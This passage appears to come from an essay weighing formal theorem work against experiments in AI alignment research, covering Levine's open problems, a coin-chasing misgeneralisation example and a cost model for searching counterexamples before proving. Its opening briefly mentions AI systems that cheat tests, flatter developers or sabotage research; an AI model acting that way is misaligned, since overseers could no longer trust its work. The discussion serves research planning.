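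The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives another reason to favour work that a machine can check. He thinks people should first aim for AI systems that can safely do alignment research as well as top human experts, then use them to solve the rest of the problem. Developers can train an AI to do a task well only if they can judge the results. Otherwise, it may learn to cheat on the test or tell them what they want to hear. He is therefore most optimistic about automating research that people can evaluate through experiments, formal methods or both. He is more worried about conceptual research, because people can often check it only by thinking about it, and alignment researchers already disagree about which work is good.

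Lean is an unusually strong check of this kind, even on an AI that is trying to sabotage the research. But it cannot check whether the definitions are the right ones. Choosing them is the difficult part of formalisation, and it is conceptual work, which is the category that worries Carlsmith. His argument favours theorems over informal reasoning, but not over experiments.

### Which theorems deserve the effort

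In *Math for AI Safety*, Lionel Levine (2026) asks other mathematicians to choose problems by how much the answers would help humanity. He wants AI systems that are legible (people can understand how they represent concepts), steerable (simple interventions change their behaviour predictably) and cooperative (they produce good outcomes when they interact with people and each other). He proposes eight open problems.

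| Problem | What it asks, in simplified form |
|---|---|
| MAIS-01 | How long a proof must two programs be able to search for before they cooperate? |
| MAIS-02 | How many observed choices reveal an agent's model of the world, if its goal is known? |
| MAIS-03 | When does a standard tool for finding concepts in a network find the real ones, and when does it merge those that occur together? |
| MAIS-04 | How much performance does a small network lose if its concepts must be easy to tell apart? |
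| MAIS-05 | When several methods solve an algebra task, how likely is training to find each one? |
| MAIS-06 | Are the geometrically simplest solutions to an addition task always ones that people can read? |
| MAIS-07 | As a simple network improves in sudden steps, does a certain measure of its complexity rise? |
| MAIS-08 | Does a network trained to fetch a coin learn to go to the coin or just to move right? |

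The last problem comes from an experiment in which an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still went right. Levine asks for the probability of this behavior in a very simple version of the game, and notes that a theorem already gives the answer for linear rules.

A small example shows why. Suppose the program receives a number *x*, which is *m* when the coin is to the right and −*m* when it is to the left. It calculates *wx* + *b* and moves right if the result is positive. In training the coin is always on the right, so *x* is always *m*. Starting from zero, each step of gradient descent changes *w* by *m* times as much as *b*, so after training *b* = *k* and *w* = *km* for some positive *k*. If someone now puts the coin on the left, the program calculates

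*km* × (−*m*) + *k* = *k*(1 − *m*²).

If *m* is 2, this is −3*k* and the program goes left to the coin, but if *m* is 0.5, it is 0.75*k* and the program goes right. The two programs behave identically in training, and which one follows the coin depends on a programmer's arbitrary choice of scale. For networks of finite width, Levine reports that the problem is still open even with two hidden units.

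Six of Levine's eight problems are about what small networks learn in training, whereas most of MIRI's agenda was about ideal agents. Experimenters can check the answers on small networks and then test whether they hold on larger ones, which partly meets Dewey's objection. However, Levine chose problems that a mathematician could start without experience in AI safety, and these are not necessarily the most important.

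AI systems also helped to write the questions. Levine reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable produced about 200 pages of open problems in one night. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then checked whether they were open, well defined and plausibly relevant to safety. In doing so, it found a gap in the published proof of Critch's 2019 theorem about proofs of limited length, and Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July 2026. Precise questions may therefore become easy to produce too. Deciding which ones matter would still take judgement, and it is too early to tell how well Levine's use of an AI for part of that decision works.

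The Alignment Project, a fund set up by the UK AI Security Institute with backing from governments, companies and philanthropists, had more than £15 million when it invited applications. The areas it wants to support include computational complexity theory, the field behind the debate theorems. It argues that high confidence in alignment will require formal guarantees as well as experiments, and hopes that someone will find concepts that do for AI security what entropy did for information theory. Such a concept would be very valuable, but entropy is one of the most successful definitions in science, so funders should expect most attempts to achieve less.

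### Searching before proving

Once a group has chosen its questions, it can save effort by searching for counterexamples before it attempts proofs. Suppose it has ten conjectures, and searches would refute six of them. Each search takes 1 unit of effort, and each proof attempt takes 10. Trying to prove all ten takes 100 units, 60 of which go to false statements. Searching first takes 10 units, and trying to prove the remaining four takes 40, for a total of 50.

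If a proof attempt takes *P* units of effort, searching first takes 10 + 4*P* units and trying to prove everything takes 10*P*. The two are equal when *P* is 10/6, or about 1.67.

| Cost of a proof attempt | Search first | Try to prove all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 5 | 30 | 50 |
| 2 | 18 | 20 |
| 1.67 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 1 | 14 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10.4 | 1 |

The effort a proof takes, relative to a search, therefore has to fall by a factor of about six before it stops mattering which is done first. If AI cuts the effort for both by a factor of ten, searching first still takes half as much total effort as proving first.

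The table makes trying to prove everything look slightly better than it is, because a failed proof attempt doesn't show that a conjecture is false. If the group then searches for counterexamples to the six conjectures it could not prove, the total is 10*P* + 6, and starting with proofs takes less effort only when *P* is below 2/3. A counterexample is often worth this extra effort because it shows which assumption is missing.

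The example also leaves out the work of defining terms and stating the conjectures. If this work takes 5 units per conjecture, it adds 50 units in either order. When a proof attempt takes 10 units and the group searches first, this work makes up half of the total of 100. When a proof attempt takes 0.1 units and the group skips the searches, it makes up 50 of the 51 units. Easier proofs would then reduce the group's total effort by nearly half, but any further reduction would have to come from better ways of writing definitions.

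### When to change the shares

A researcher has the strongest case for pursuing a theorem when the question is already precise, a few days of searching have not found a counterexample, and somebody would act differently if they knew the answer. The case is weaker if the first two years would go into definitions that others may reject, or if the same researcher could run a decisive experiment in a month.

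A group should watch where its projects fail. If most of its conjectures turn out to be false, it should spend more on searches and small models. If its proofs succeed but reviewers keep finding that the formal statements mean the wrong thing, hiring another person who knows both Lean and alignment will help more than buying more computing time. If experimenters keep finding results that nobody can explain, such as the agent ignoring the coin, giving theory a larger share makes sense because the theorists have something to predict.

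A funder should give theorems a larger share if developers begin to change their training methods because of them, or if predictions proved for very small networks also hold in large ones. A long delay in building more capable AI, which MIRI now campaigns for, would also strengthen the case by giving slower programmes time to finish. The share should shrink if results continue to apply only to ideal agents, or if only the people who proved them value them. Open Philanthropy tried to apply this last test in 2016 and found few people qualified to judge. Paying independent experts to spend weeks on a handful of theoretical results would cost little compared with grants of several million dollars, and would give the next funding decision a firmer basis than one enthusiastic review.
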